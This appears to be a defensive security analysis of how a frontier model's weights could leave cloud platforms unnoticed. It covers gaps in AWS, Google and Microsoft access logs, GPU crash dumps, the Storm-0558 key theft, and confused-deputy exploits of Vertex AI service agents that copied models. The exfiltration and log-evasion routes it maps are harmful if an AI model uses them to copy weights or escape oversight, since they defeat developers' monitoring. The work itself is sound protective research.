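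Redford and Kuan describe a dedicated AWS log that receives every administrative request to a Nitro server, including failed ones. The Nitro development team created and manages the log. AWS monitors it continuously for suspicious patterns, and an internal team that plays the attacker regularly tests whether staff respond. AWS would have a good chance of catching an employee who started probing servers, but the model's developer would not see the log entries.

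Encryption keys could give the developer a second source of evidence if it controlled them. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes two options for fine-tuned models. By default, Bedrock uses keys that AWS owns, and the customer cannot view or manage them or audit their use. A customer that supplies its own key can use AWS's audit log to track Bedrock's requests to use the key. It can also withdraw Bedrock's permission to use the key, after which Bedrock can no longer open the model.

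Those rules are for end customers with fine-tuned models. For the developer's original model, the choice of key presumably depends on the developer's agreement with AWS. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on Bedrock can monitor use of the key to its private copy and cut off access. If AWS also uses its own keys for the original, the developer that trained it can do neither, though AWS can audit those keys.

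The table sets out some ways a copy could leave Bedrock, judging by AWS's published designs.

| Route | What stands in the way | Where evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| An operator tries to enter an inference machine | No login tools; restricted commands | AWS's log of administrative requests |
| An approved update sends weights out | Code review and signing | AWS's software and network records |
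| An automated service copies the stored file for an unauthorised purpose | Permissions in AWS's accounts | AWS's storage and key logs, if it records reads |
| A hypervisor flaw exposes memory to another tenant | Nitro's isolation, with a partial proof on Graviton5 | Possibly nowhere |

The third route deserves the most attention because a service identity with permission to read the weights doesn't need to log in. In every case, the developer has to rely on AWS to notice the copy and report it.

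A claim that staff cannot read the weights is different from a commitment to tell the developer if someone does, which matters when a control fails. The contracts may well promise prompt notice, but AWS can report only what it has recognised, and the developer has no independent record to check against. A developer that hears nothing from AWS therefore can't tell whether nobody has copied the model, AWS has missed the copy, or AWS is still investigating.

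### OpenAI's models and the other clouds

OpenAI is now in the same position. AWS sells GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock and offers a preview service for building AI agents with OpenAI's models, which runs all its inference on Bedrock. The same provider's controls therefore protect closed models from two of the leading developers. That may be good for security, since AWS can afford more specialists than most of the companies whose models it hosts. But a single unnoticed weakness in Bedrock could expose both companies' weights.

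Anthropic also sells Claude through Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. The important difference between such services is who runs the inference machines, which a customer can't tell from the service's name. A provider can hold the weights itself, as AWS does in Bedrock, or it can sell access and pass each prompt to servers that the developer runs, in which case it never needs a copy of the weights. In the second case, the developer keeps its own access approvals, bandwidth limits and logs, but the end customer has to trust the developer with its prompts, which Bedrock's customers are paying to avoid.

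## When provider staff open a renter's data: Google's Access Transparency and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

A developer that keeps its weights in rented storage can log every read by its own people and programs, but those logs don't normally show a provider employee opening the same file with internal tools. AWS addresses this with zero operator access, which means building machines its staff cannot log in to. Google and Microsoft say their staff occasionally need to see a renter's data, and each lets the renter find out about it. Google's Access Transparency gives the renter a log of what Google's staff did. Microsoft's staff request the renter's permission beforehand through Customer Lockbox.

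### What an Access Transparency entry contains

Access Transparency logs the actions of Google personnel, whereas Google's ordinary audit logs cover those of the renter's own organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*. Access Transparency covered six services when it first became generally available, according to eWeek's *New ‘Transparency’ Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data*. It now covers more than 100, and Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* says it is on by default for every organisation.

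An Access Transparency entry lists the resource, the action, the time, the reason, and the person's job category, employer, desk country and the country they connected from, but not their name. In Google's sample entry, an engineer with a desk in the United States connected from Canada and read one file in a storage bucket while working on a numbered support case. If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent accessed the data and the location fields are blank.

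Google uses five reason codes: a support request from the customer, maintenance started by Google, a response to a production alert, a review for security or abuse, and a legal demand. Support requests are the easiest to check because the entry includes the case number. A developer that never opened that case, or opened it about something else, has good grounds to complain. For maintenance, Google doesn't share its internal ticket numbers, so the developer has nothing to compare the entry with.

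The entries are also vague about copying. One field shows that the employee had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that this "is not confirmation that Customer Data was accessed". None of the documented fields records how many bytes were read or where they went. An engineer who looked at the first few lines of a weights file might therefore leave much the same entry as one who copied all of it. A developer would be wise to treat every such entry for its weights bucket as a possible copy, which should be manageable because staff should have little reason to open that bucket.

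Google advertises the entries as near real-time, and in the sample the logging system received the record about 13 seconds after its timestamp. But the developer has to set up its own alerts, and someone has to monitor them.

### Access Approval adds a veto

Access Transparency reports access only after it has happened. Access Approval, an optional addition, makes Google's staff wait for the renter's consent. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the renter receives each request by email or automated message, approves or denies it, and can revoke an active approval. Google signs each approval cryptographically, and the renter can supply the signing key. A cautious developer could approve only requests tied to its own support cases.

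Google may bypass the veto during a time-sensitive outage by approving its own request, which the log then marks as auto-approved. The developer learns of the access but can't stop it. Google disables auto-approval in two products for customers with strict European or national requirements. Access Approval also has all the exclusions of Access Transparency, so a developer can't veto the kinds of access that Google leaves out of the log.

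### The five exclusions

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five situations in which staff or systems can access content without creating an entry.

**Legal bans on notice.** A government may order Google to hand over data and forbid it from telling the customer. Access under such a ban is left out of the log, whatever the type of file, so a read of stored weights could go unlogged. If there is no ban, the access appears in the log under the code for legal demands. The other check is Google's legal team. Google Cloud says that only this team can create the justification for such access, and that it reviews the order, notifies the customer when the law permits and considers objecting. Google's policy is to send governments to the customer first.

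**Access the renter granted.** A developer might give a Google engineer access to its weights bucket, perhaps to get help with slow loading. The ordinary audit logs record the engineer's reads "when enabled", but logging for reads of stored files is off by default. The developer would have a log entry for the grant but possibly none for the reads. This is the easiest of the five to fix, because the developer can turn on read logging and remove the permission when the work is finished.

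Access Transparency doesn't log staff queries that aren't aimed at a customer's data. Google's example is an employee who asks for the average size of records in a database shared by several customers. Deliberately opening a weights file shouldn't fall under this exception, but a query about file sizes might, and it could show which customers store files of several terabytes. Google decides what an access was aimed at, and it names no separate check for this exception.

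**Resource names.** Google staff can see project IDs and the names of buckets and virtual machines without creating an Access Transparency log entry. If a bucket is named after an unreleased model, an insider could learn where to look for the weights. Google again describes no further check on this access. Developers can protect themselves by choosing names that don't reveal what the resources hold.

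The exclusion for **standard automated systems** matters most for weights. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists what such systems do with customer data, including indexing, caching, splitting and backing it up. Caching and backup both make copies, so a second complete set of the weights could easily exist for a good reason with no Access Transparency entry.

Google checks the code here rather than each read. It verifies that the job runs code checked into production, that the code has an identified owner, and that more than one person reviewed it for security and privacy. Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the software that runs Google's internal programs, enforces such reviews, and a central security team monitors internal logs of any exceptions. These rules would make it hard for an employee to run a private script against a customer's bucket. But if reviewers missed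 a few malicious lines in a backup program, the program would count as standard code and its reads would not appear in the developer's log. Signed updates on Amazon Bedrock have the same weakness.

### A partial view of the automated systems

Developers can recover some of this information through their encryption keys. Google's *Key Access Justifications* feature attaches a reason to each use of a renter's key, including use by automated systems. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, it works only with Assured Workloads, a product for customers with regulatory requirements. Some versions let the renter refuse requests based on the reason given.

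Two codes could be particularly useful for catching an insider. Google uses them to mark an otherwise ordinary key request as "modified" if, in the previous seven days, a Google administrator reset the organisation's root-access account or a Google emergency operation touched something in the same project or folder. A developer could set an alert for these codes, and it would rarely go off.

Another code is much less informative because it could mean access by the customer, by an automated system or by Google's support staff. Google uses it when a technical fault prevents it from giving a precise reason. Google recommends that customers allow requests with this code, because refusing them could cause an outage. Like other key logs, the feature covers only the step at which stored data becomes readable.

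### Limits that depend on the service

Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists no special limits for Cloud Storage, virtual machines and their disks, or Cloud TPU, which rents out Google's own AI chips, though the general exclusions still apply. Access Transparency logging for Cloud TPU became generally available in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes*.

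The entry for Google's AI platform, formerly Vertex AI and now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, warns by contrast that Google personnel's access to customers' data "isn't always logged". Documentation under the old name explains some of the gaps. Google Cloud excludes custom containers that answer requests using custom-trained models. A container packages a program with the files it needs to run, and this is an obvious way for a developer to put its own model on the platform. The 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* also left out several components, including image-model tuning and a tool for retrieving documents.

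A developer that rents plain storage and machines therefore gets better coverage than one that deploys the same model through the AI platform, even though the AI platform is where Google's staff could most reasonably expect to find a model.

The logs may not help if the developer gives Google a model to sell. Google defines customer data as data provided through the services under a customer's account, so weights in Google's own account may not count, as with AWS's promises about Bedrock. The developer would have to negotiate for equivalent records.

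### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Customer Lockbox resembles Access Approval more than Access Transparency. Microsoft says the process usually starts with a support ticket. If an engineer can't solve the problem with standard tools, they request temporary extra permissions through an internal system. The system checks the scope of the request and how the engineer logged in, and may require a manager's approval. If the work needs direct access to customer data, the customer receives a Lockbox request. If the customer doesn't approve it within four days, it expires and the engineer gets no access. An approval lasts for a stated period.

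Customer Lockbox is free, but a customer needs an Azure support plan and an administrator has to switch it on. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) counted 42 supported services. Microsoft's list includes Azure Storage, virtual machines and its OpenAI service.

Lockbox logs record that someone created, approved or denied a request, or that it expired. Microsoft doesn't describe them as listing the files an engineer opened after approval. So a developer might approve two hours of work on a storage fault and have no Lockbox entry showing whether the engineer read the weights. Google's log is better here because it names the resource, though it can't show how much of it the employee copied.

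Microsoft has three main exceptions, which Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, an independent analyst's report, also lists:

- In emergencies, staff can act without a request to restore a service, prevent data loss or investigate a security or abuse incident. A read of weights could fall under this. An investigation into a suspected theft might even give more people access to the model. Microsoft says that such events are rare, that most don't require customer data and that outside auditors examine its controls.
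- An engineer may see customer data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to trace a fault. Microsoft considers it rare for this to expose a meaningful amount of data. That is reassuring for weights, since a thief needs nearly the whole file.
- Legal demands don't trigger a request. Unlike Google's exclusion, this applies whether or not the law forbids notice, although Microsoft has a separate policy on government requests.

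The two companies differ most in emergencies. Google can skip the customer's approval but still writes an Access Transparency entry for supported services. Microsoft's emergency access produces no Lockbox request, so the customer has no Lockbox record of it. Miller advises customers to manage their own encryption keys first and treat Lockbox as an extra. This is sensible advice for stored weights, but managing the keys helps less while the model is running.

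### Four accesses to one bucket

Suppose a developer stores its weights as a file in a Google Cloud Storage bucket and keeps the default logging settings. In one week, Google's staff and systems access the file four times. A Google engineer opens it while working on the developer's support case. Another Google engineer, whom the developer gave permission months ago, downloads it. Google's backup system copies it. Google staff also copy it to comply with a court order that forbids them from telling the developer.

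| Access | Access Transparency | Ordinary audit logs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a support case | Yes, with the case number | No |
| Engineer with the developer's permission | No | Only if the developer has switched on logging of reads |
| Backup system | No | Probably not, though a key log may show a request to unlock the file |
| Secret court order | No | Probably not |

With the default settings, the developer sees one of the four. With read logging on, it also sees the second engineer. Key Access Justifications might show that an automated system unlocked the file, but not that the system made a backup.

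On Azure, the support visit would produce a Lockbox request if the developer had enabled the feature. The court order would not.

### The providers' case for leaving things out

The legal exclusion is the easiest to defend, because a provider that warned a customer in defiance of a court order would be breaking the law.

One argument for leaving automated access out of the log is volume. Google says that a renter's keys are "most often accessed by automated systems" doing the renter's own work. Logging every such access could bury the few entries for access by people, which most customers care about more. But a developer needs entries for automated access to only a handful of files. Google already produces reason codes for automated key use, so a narrower log for selected buckets seems feasible.

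Another argument is that no human sees the data. This is a good reason to worry less about a bank's letters or a hospital's records, where much of the harm comes from somebody reading them, but a much weaker one for weights. The harm there comes from somebody getting a copy, so a program that sends the file to the wrong place does all the damage without anyone looking at it.

Besides providing the customer's log, Google monitors staff access to customer data in real time, and security teams separate from the engineers investigate violations. But its descriptions of the rule against acting alone are not quite consistent. Google's 2025 account says that staff can't access customer data without another person's approval, but then lists that approval as a condition only "if required by the tools". Another Google Cloud page calls access by one person alone "extremely difficult". These controls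 probably give Google a good chance of catching a careless insider, but the developer can't check the internal records behind them.

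## Secrets carried out in crash dumps: the stolen Microsoft signing key

When a program or machine fails, many systems save the contents of memory to a file called a crash dump. If a secret was in memory, it may be in the dump too, and engineers may copy the dump to another network for debugging. The secret can leave this way without anyone opening its original file or requesting the encryption key, so the storage and key logs that a developer relies on don't record the copy.

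The best-known suspected case of a secret leaving in a crash dump involves a Microsoft signing key, which hackers used in 2023 to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft first traced the theft to a crash dump but later withdrew much of that explanation. When a US government review ended in March 2024, the company still did not know how the key got out.

### How a dump is made and where it goes

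*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025), a guide from the developers of the inference software vLLM, describes what usually happens when a program crashes. The processor hits an error while carrying out an instruction and hands control to the operating system, which ends the program and, depending on its settings, saves the program's memory and running state to a file.

The settings also determine how much memory the file captures. On Windows, a "complete" dump records everything in the system's memory, which may include data from any program running at the time, according to Microsoft. A kernel dump covers the core of the operating system and leaves out ordinary applications. It is typically about a third the size of the machine's physical memory, according to Microsoft's *Kernel Memory Dump*. A "small" dump is 64 kilobytes.

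Engineers often study a dump away from the server that produced it, because that server has to return to service and may lack debugging tools. Much cloud software also runs in containers, which disappear when a task fails and take the dump with them, so You suggests saving dumps to persistent storage. This helps with debugging, but it means a copy of the memory can outlast the container.

The dump may end up on a less guarded network. Microsoft's staff reach the production systems that serve customers through dedicated accounts and secure workstations, and they can't use email or browse the web there. The corporate network allows both, which exposes its users to phishing and malware. A dump moved from production to the corporate network is just as sensitive, but attackers can more easily steal an account that can open it.

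### Microsoft's account of September 2023

When someone logs in to an online service, the identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user to other systems. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and other systems, such as mail, check the signature. Anyone with the key can forge tokens and read other people's mail without their passwords.

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

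Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It delayed the retirement, and that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to replacing them by hand. A separate flaw let tokens signed with the consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

In Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September, the company gave this explanation of the theft:

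1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a dump.
2. The dump should have left out the key, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of two operations) let the key in, and Microsoft's systems didn't detect it.
3. Staff believed the dump held no key and moved it to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network.
4. Microsoft's scans for stray credentials missed the key there too.
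5. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs showing the group taking the dump, which it attributed to its log retention policies. It still called this theft "the most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key. According to The Stack's *Microsoft’s “top notch” China hack post-mortem was "troubling" speculation*, the explanation was detailed and embarrassing enough to be convincing, and one commentator called the report "top notch".

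### The missing dump

Microsoft had never found a dump containing the key. The Board reports that the company realised soon after publishing its account that it was inaccurate, and told the Board so in November 2023. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", and corrected the public page only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly about its plans.

Microsoft also wrote in the correction that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure signing environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. The first version had implied that moving dumps out was standard procedure. Microsoft now wrote that it wasn't, though the company hadn't prohibited it. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group then used an engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment.

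The Board was more sceptical of the dump theory. Microsoft had 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation and that an attacker broke the encryption with a quantum computer. According to the Board, Microsoft had no dump to support the dump theory and so considered it no more likely than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "leading hypothesis" in the correction, although that wording could also cover key material that left in some other kind of file.

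There is better evidence that Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account. Microsoft told the Board that the group had access to its corporate network through such an account between April and August 2021. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device when it bought the company and gave the engineer corporate credentials. It also believes the group reached sensitive identity data. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key, but it suspects a link because it knows of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network.

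Because its records were poor, Microsoft could neither confirm nor rule out its theory that the key escaped in a crash dump. The case is therefore stronger evidence of the harm done by poor records than of a secret escaping in a dump. The Board considered a loss through unknown means far more serious than one with a known cause, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft replied that it had mobilised its engineers to deal with old infrastructure and improve its processes, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber review board blames cascading Microsoft failures for Chinese hack*.

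### Logs for customers who paid more

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 16 June 2023, one of its analysts saw several alerts from a rule the department had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule flagged unusual mailbox access recorded in a log called MailItemsAccessed. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium auditing product, which the department had through its expensive G5 licence. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had similar logging.

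Buying the log would not have been enough to detect the intrusion. The suspicious entries could have passed for normal activity, and the rule that flagged them had raised false alarms before. The State Department's analysts had dealt with unusual mailbox access for three years and had worked out which programs normally opened the department's mail. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail.

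Victims without the premium product had trouble investigating afterwards. Microsoft switched the log on for them, but it had never collected entries for the period of the intrusion. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that 21 June was the date the group had accessed its data, but the first access was on 6 June, according to other audit logs that Microsoft provided later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the logs too. Microsoft dated the start of the whole campaign to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs are normally kept for only 30 days.

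In July 2023, within weeks of the discovery, Microsoft promised customers on the standard plan detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. It also doubled the standard plan's default retention from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft said premium customers would keep their default of one year, with an option to extend it to ten. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later announced that every federal agency using the auditing product would get the expanded logs regardless of its licence. Microsoft told customers they still had to switch on some of the new entries themselves, including records of searches in mail and documents.

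These changes make it easier to spot an intruder who is reading mail now. They would have done little to explain the theft of the key, because about 26 months passed between the crash in April 2021 and the discovery in June 2023. Microsoft has since begun keeping audit logs of its identity systems for two years, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Even if it had done so earlier, the logs available in June 2023 would have missed the crash and covered only the later part of the engineer's compromise.

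The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and the systems that hold them, and keep the logs until at least two years after a key goes out of use. It suggested keeping some valuable types of log for ten years or more. A similar rule would suit weights, which stay valuable as long as the model is competitive and perhaps longer.

The Board also wanted customers to receive logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, free of charge and for at least six months. If providers followed this literally, a developer could see a provider's backup system reading the developer's weights.

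### From a key to a model

Crash dumps can include both the GPU memory and the main memory that hold a running model's weights. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for a debugging tool, describes GPU core dumps, which record the state of a GPU when a program on it fails. The feature is off by default, but when it is on, the standard settings save the GPU's memory and also trigger a dump of the program's main memory.

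Developers of inference software increasingly use GPU dumps. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, by the vLLM developers, describes this trend and explains that engineers can also request a dump from a program that has frozen, so a dump can exist without a crash.

You estimates that a full dump from a large model would be hundreds of gigabytes. For example, if a 2.8-terabyte model, roughly the size of Kimi K3, is divided evenly among four servers, each server holds 700 gigabytes of weights. The table compares a dump of that size with a signing key.

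| | Signing key | Dump from one of four servers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes | 700 gigabytes |
| Transfer at 10 gigabits per second | Almost instant | 9 minutes |
| Transfer at 1 megabit per second | Under a tenth of a second | 65 days |
| What the thief gets | The whole secret | A quarter of the model |
| Where the thief uses it | On the victim's systems | On the thief's own hardware |
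| What the owner can do | Cancel the key | Nothing that disables the copy |

A quarter of a model is of little use alone, so the thief would need a dump from each of the four positions. The dumps could come from different groups of servers, because every group running the model loads the same weights. If a company keeps its dumps for months, unrelated crashes could gradually supply a complete set. A smaller model of a few hundred billion parameters might fit on one server, so a single dump could contain all of its weights.

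The thief would also have to extract the weights from the dump. A dump is an image of memory, with the weights mixed in with prompts and temporary data and arranged to suit the inference software. An insider who knew that software would find the extraction much easier than an outsider would.

This route is easier to notice than the theft of a key. A server that crashes stops answering requests. NVIDIA warns that a program may appear frozen while it writes a GPU dump, and a file of several hundred gigabytes can fill a disk. Somebody also has to enable GPU dumps, and a developer that logs configuration changes should have a record of that. The file then has to cross a network, where a bandwidth limit would slow it down.

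Every step of a leak through crash dumps has an innocent explanation, since servers crash, crashes produce large files, and engineers upload those files for debugging. Honeypots don't help because this kind of leak doesn't involve reading a stored weights file, real or fake. By default, a GPU dump's filename contains only the time, the machine and the program's process number, so a storage administrator may not know that the file contains part of a model. If the provider runs the service, its engineers would handle the crash and the dump, and the model's developer might not hear about either.

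A developer would also lack the later evidence that exposed Storm-0558, because someone who has copied a model can run it on a private machine and never contact the developer again. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's mail servers, which created the log entries the State Department noticed. After Microsoft cancelled the key, the group's further attempts to use it helped investigators see what it had reached.

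The threat to weights is an inference from how dumps work. Storm-0558 stole a key, and even for the key the dump remains unproven.

### Keeping weights out of dumps

A signing key can be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs data internally, so the key need not enter a server's ordinary memory, where a crash dump could capture it. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it stored its signing keys in such modules and had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory is protected from the host. According to Microsoft, about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for its business identity service had also moved by November 2025. No comparable module could hold a frontier model, because the accelerators need all of the weights to answer prompts.

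The surest defence for weights is to make no dumps on the servers that hold them. At least one source already advises against enabling GPU dumps in production, though for speed rather than secrecy. NVIDIA offers a setting that records the error and its location without writing a dump file. Rare faults then take longer to diagnose, and AWS accepts a similar drawback with its Nitro servers.

Filtered dumps are a good compromise, since engineers can find many bugs without the weights. You's recommended settings leave out the GPU's memory, mainly to save space. In one of the vLLM examples, a dump of a frozen program made with these settings contained 0 bytes of the GPU's main memory, took a fraction of a second and still identified the line of code at fault. But these filters apply only to the GPU, so part of the model may still escape in the dump of the computer's main memory unless a developer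 deals with that too. On Linux, a program can exclude areas of its memory from dumps, according to Ubuntu's manual.

Confidential computing provides another barrier, because core dumps work on GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode only if someone has selected a special mode for development tools. A developer that uses attestation to decide which machines may decrypt its weights could presumably refuse any machine in the development-tools mode.

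Encrypting each dump as the server writes it would protect against someone who steals the file from debugging storage. It wouldn't stop an intruder using the account of an engineer who is allowed to decrypt dumps, which is close to the route Microsoft suspects, but it would at least create a log entry when somebody requested the decryption key.

Keys and passwords often have a recognisable format that scanners look for, though Microsoft found limitations even in those tools. Weights are long runs of numbers with no such format, but their size makes them detectable. A rule could block any dump above a few gigabytes from leaving production until a second person had checked it. Someone could evade this by splitting the file, so the rule would work better against mistakes than against a determined insider.

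Microsoft now prohibits taking crash dumps out of the production environment for debugging. A developer that did the same could apply its usual approval rules to anyone who needed to open one. It should also delete dumps within days but keep for years the records of who created, opened or moved them. On a provider-run service, only the provider can make these choices, so the developer would need to negotiate them in its contract.

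## Provider-run identities that can read a renter's data: Google's Vertex AI

Copying a model through a program that already has permission to open the weights file is much easier than piecing it together from crash dumps. Cloud providers run many such programs, since a service that trains or serves a model has to read it from storage. Each program uses a service identity, an account that the provider creates and runs so that its services can work on a renter's data. Anyone who gains control of that identity can read the same data, and the log records the service's name instead of the person's.

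Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers did this several times on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. They worked in their own test projects, and none of them reported reaching a frontier model such as Gemini or Claude. But a frontier developer that keeps weights on such a platform depends on the same kind of identity.

### Accounts the renter never created

Google calls its service identities "service agents". Google Cloud says it usually creates one when a customer first uses a service. It automatically gives many of them a role, or set of permissions, covering the customer's whole project, which is Google's container for machines, storage and permissions, much like an AWS account. The agent doesn't appear in the project's list of accounts, and the page that shows permissions hides it unless the customer ticks a box. The audit log records the role being granted,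 under the name of another Google account that manages these roles.

Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists nine agents for Vertex AI's main interface alone, and six of them automatically get a role across the project. Google can add more at any time. *BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a security conference, describes a researcher's map of 200 Google service agents with 4,353 permissions among them. Few customers are likely to have reviewed them all.

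Some of the permissions are broad. Security Boulevard (2022) warned that the agent for Cloud Functions, which runs small programs on demand, could read everything in a project's storage buckets by default. Google Cloud states that the default agent for its AI platform can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery. That agent's role lets it read, create, change and delete stored files, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*.

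Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a bucket, and a researcher turns on Vertex AI in the same project for an unrelated experiment. Google then creates the service agent, which can read the weights unless another rule blocks it, even though nobody at the developer decided to give it access.

Google also gives a training job or served model its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it. That identity's permissions determine what the job or model can read. This is practical because a service may run for months after the engineer who launched it has left. But it means that someone who isn't allowed to read the weights may be allowed to start a job that can read them.

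The log of such a job is harder to interpret than the log of an employee's actions. Google concedes that it "can be hard to tell" on whose behalf a service agent acted, and why. For some agents, the log now includes the original requester and the job number. For the others, an investigator has to guess from the time of the read which job caused it.

### Hardy's compiler

This problem is much older than cloud computing. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

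Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name as the file for debugging output. The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

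Hardy argued that the code for writing the output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone gets to use its own permissions on their behalf.

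Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", which combine the name of a file with the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler.

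Most cloud services still control access with names and lists of permissions. A request names a bucket or a role, and the service acts on it with whatever authority the service itself has.

### AppSync and the source-account condition

Companies use AWS AppSync to build the interfaces through which apps fetch data. Each company creates a role with access to its data and lets AppSync use it. AppSync is supposed to reject roles from accounts other than the customer's own. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reported a way around this check. An outsider who knew the identifier of another company's AppSync role could get the service to use it and reach any data the role covered.

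Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it five days later. AWS (2022) attributed the flaw to how AppSync handled upper- and lower-case letters.

The victim would have had trouble noticing the attack, because AppSync would have appeared in its log as the caller, with AppSync's address as the source. Datadog suggested looking for a burst of refused requests, which might come from an attacker guessing a role's permissions, or for a role that suddenly does something new. An attacker who already knew what the role normally did could avoid producing either sign.

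AWS searched its logs back to the launch of AppSync and concluded that the only misuse was between accounts the researcher owned. Its records must therefore have linked each request to the account behind it, a link that the log entry published by Datadog doesn't contain.

AWS also offers customers a partial defence. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains that a rule letting an AWS service into a bucket normally approves the service, not whoever configured it. AWS services can attach information about the account, resource or organisation they are acting for, and customers can require a match. A developer could therefore let a service read the weights only when it is acting for the developer's own account. This is fairly close to what Hardy wanted, because the service has to identify whose authority it is using. The role in Datadog's example had no such condition.

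Customers can apply the condition across a whole organisation instead of adding it to each bucket. But AWS warns that some services don't support every condition, and recommends using conditions as one layer of defence among several. AWS's sample organisation-wide rule skips requests that arrive without the source information, to avoid breaking services that don't send it. The condition also relies on the service reporting the right account. And it can't stop a request that comes from inside the developer's own account, which is the usual situation in the Vertex AI cases.

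### What researchers reached on Vertex AI

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first of these cases in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024). Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws.

One involved custom training, in which Vertex AI runs customers' own training code on machines in a project that Google owns. The code ran with a service agent's permissions. Unit 42 found that a user who was allowed to create training jobs could use the agent to read and export data from all the storage buckets in the customer's project. As with Hardy's compiler, the deputy used its own permissions to carry out the user's instructions.

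The other flaw involved serving models. A packaged model can contain code as well as weights, so a company that downloads a malicious model from a public site and deploys it may run an attacker's code. On Vertex AI, that code ran under the identity used to serve predictions. This identity had only read access, but it could read the other models deployed from the same project, and Unit 42 used it to copy every deployed model in its test project.

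The copied files included adapters for fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces, and it works only with the base model. Google had disabled the export button for these models in its control panel, so the service identity could copy files that the customer couldn't download. Unit 42 did not report copying the base models, which would be more comparable to frontier weights. Google fixed both flaws.

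In *Double Agent* (January 2026), Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber reported two more routes. They found that users with few permissions could take over service agents that Vertex AI attached to its machines by default, and that those agents could read the project's storage. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to make a change.

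Google's answer has some merit, since it publishes the agents' permissions and customers decide who may run code in their projects. But an administrator who gives a junior colleague a narrow role will reasonably expect that colleague's access to stay narrow, and would have to study a second, hidden account to discover that it doesn't.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined one of the same service agents, the default identity for AI agents that customers deploy on the platform. Unit 42 built a malicious agent in a test project and used it to obtain the identity's credentials. These credentials let Unit 42 read every storage bucket in the project and some of Google's own restricted software. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the disclosure to 31 March.

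Google was more accommodating this time. It changed the process for deploying agents, revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own. It also confirmed that other controls stop the service agent from altering the software Google supplies to all customers. Unit 42 did not report that Google had reduced the default permissions.

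The most serious 2026 finding concerned the software library that customers use to upload models. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reports that the library could send a model to a storage bucket without checking who owned it. A stranger with no access to the victim's project could receive the upload and swap the model for one containing hostile code. When the victim deployed the replacement, the code ran under the prediction identity and could read models from other deployments. In Unit 42's test, it could read the full trained weights of one of those models.

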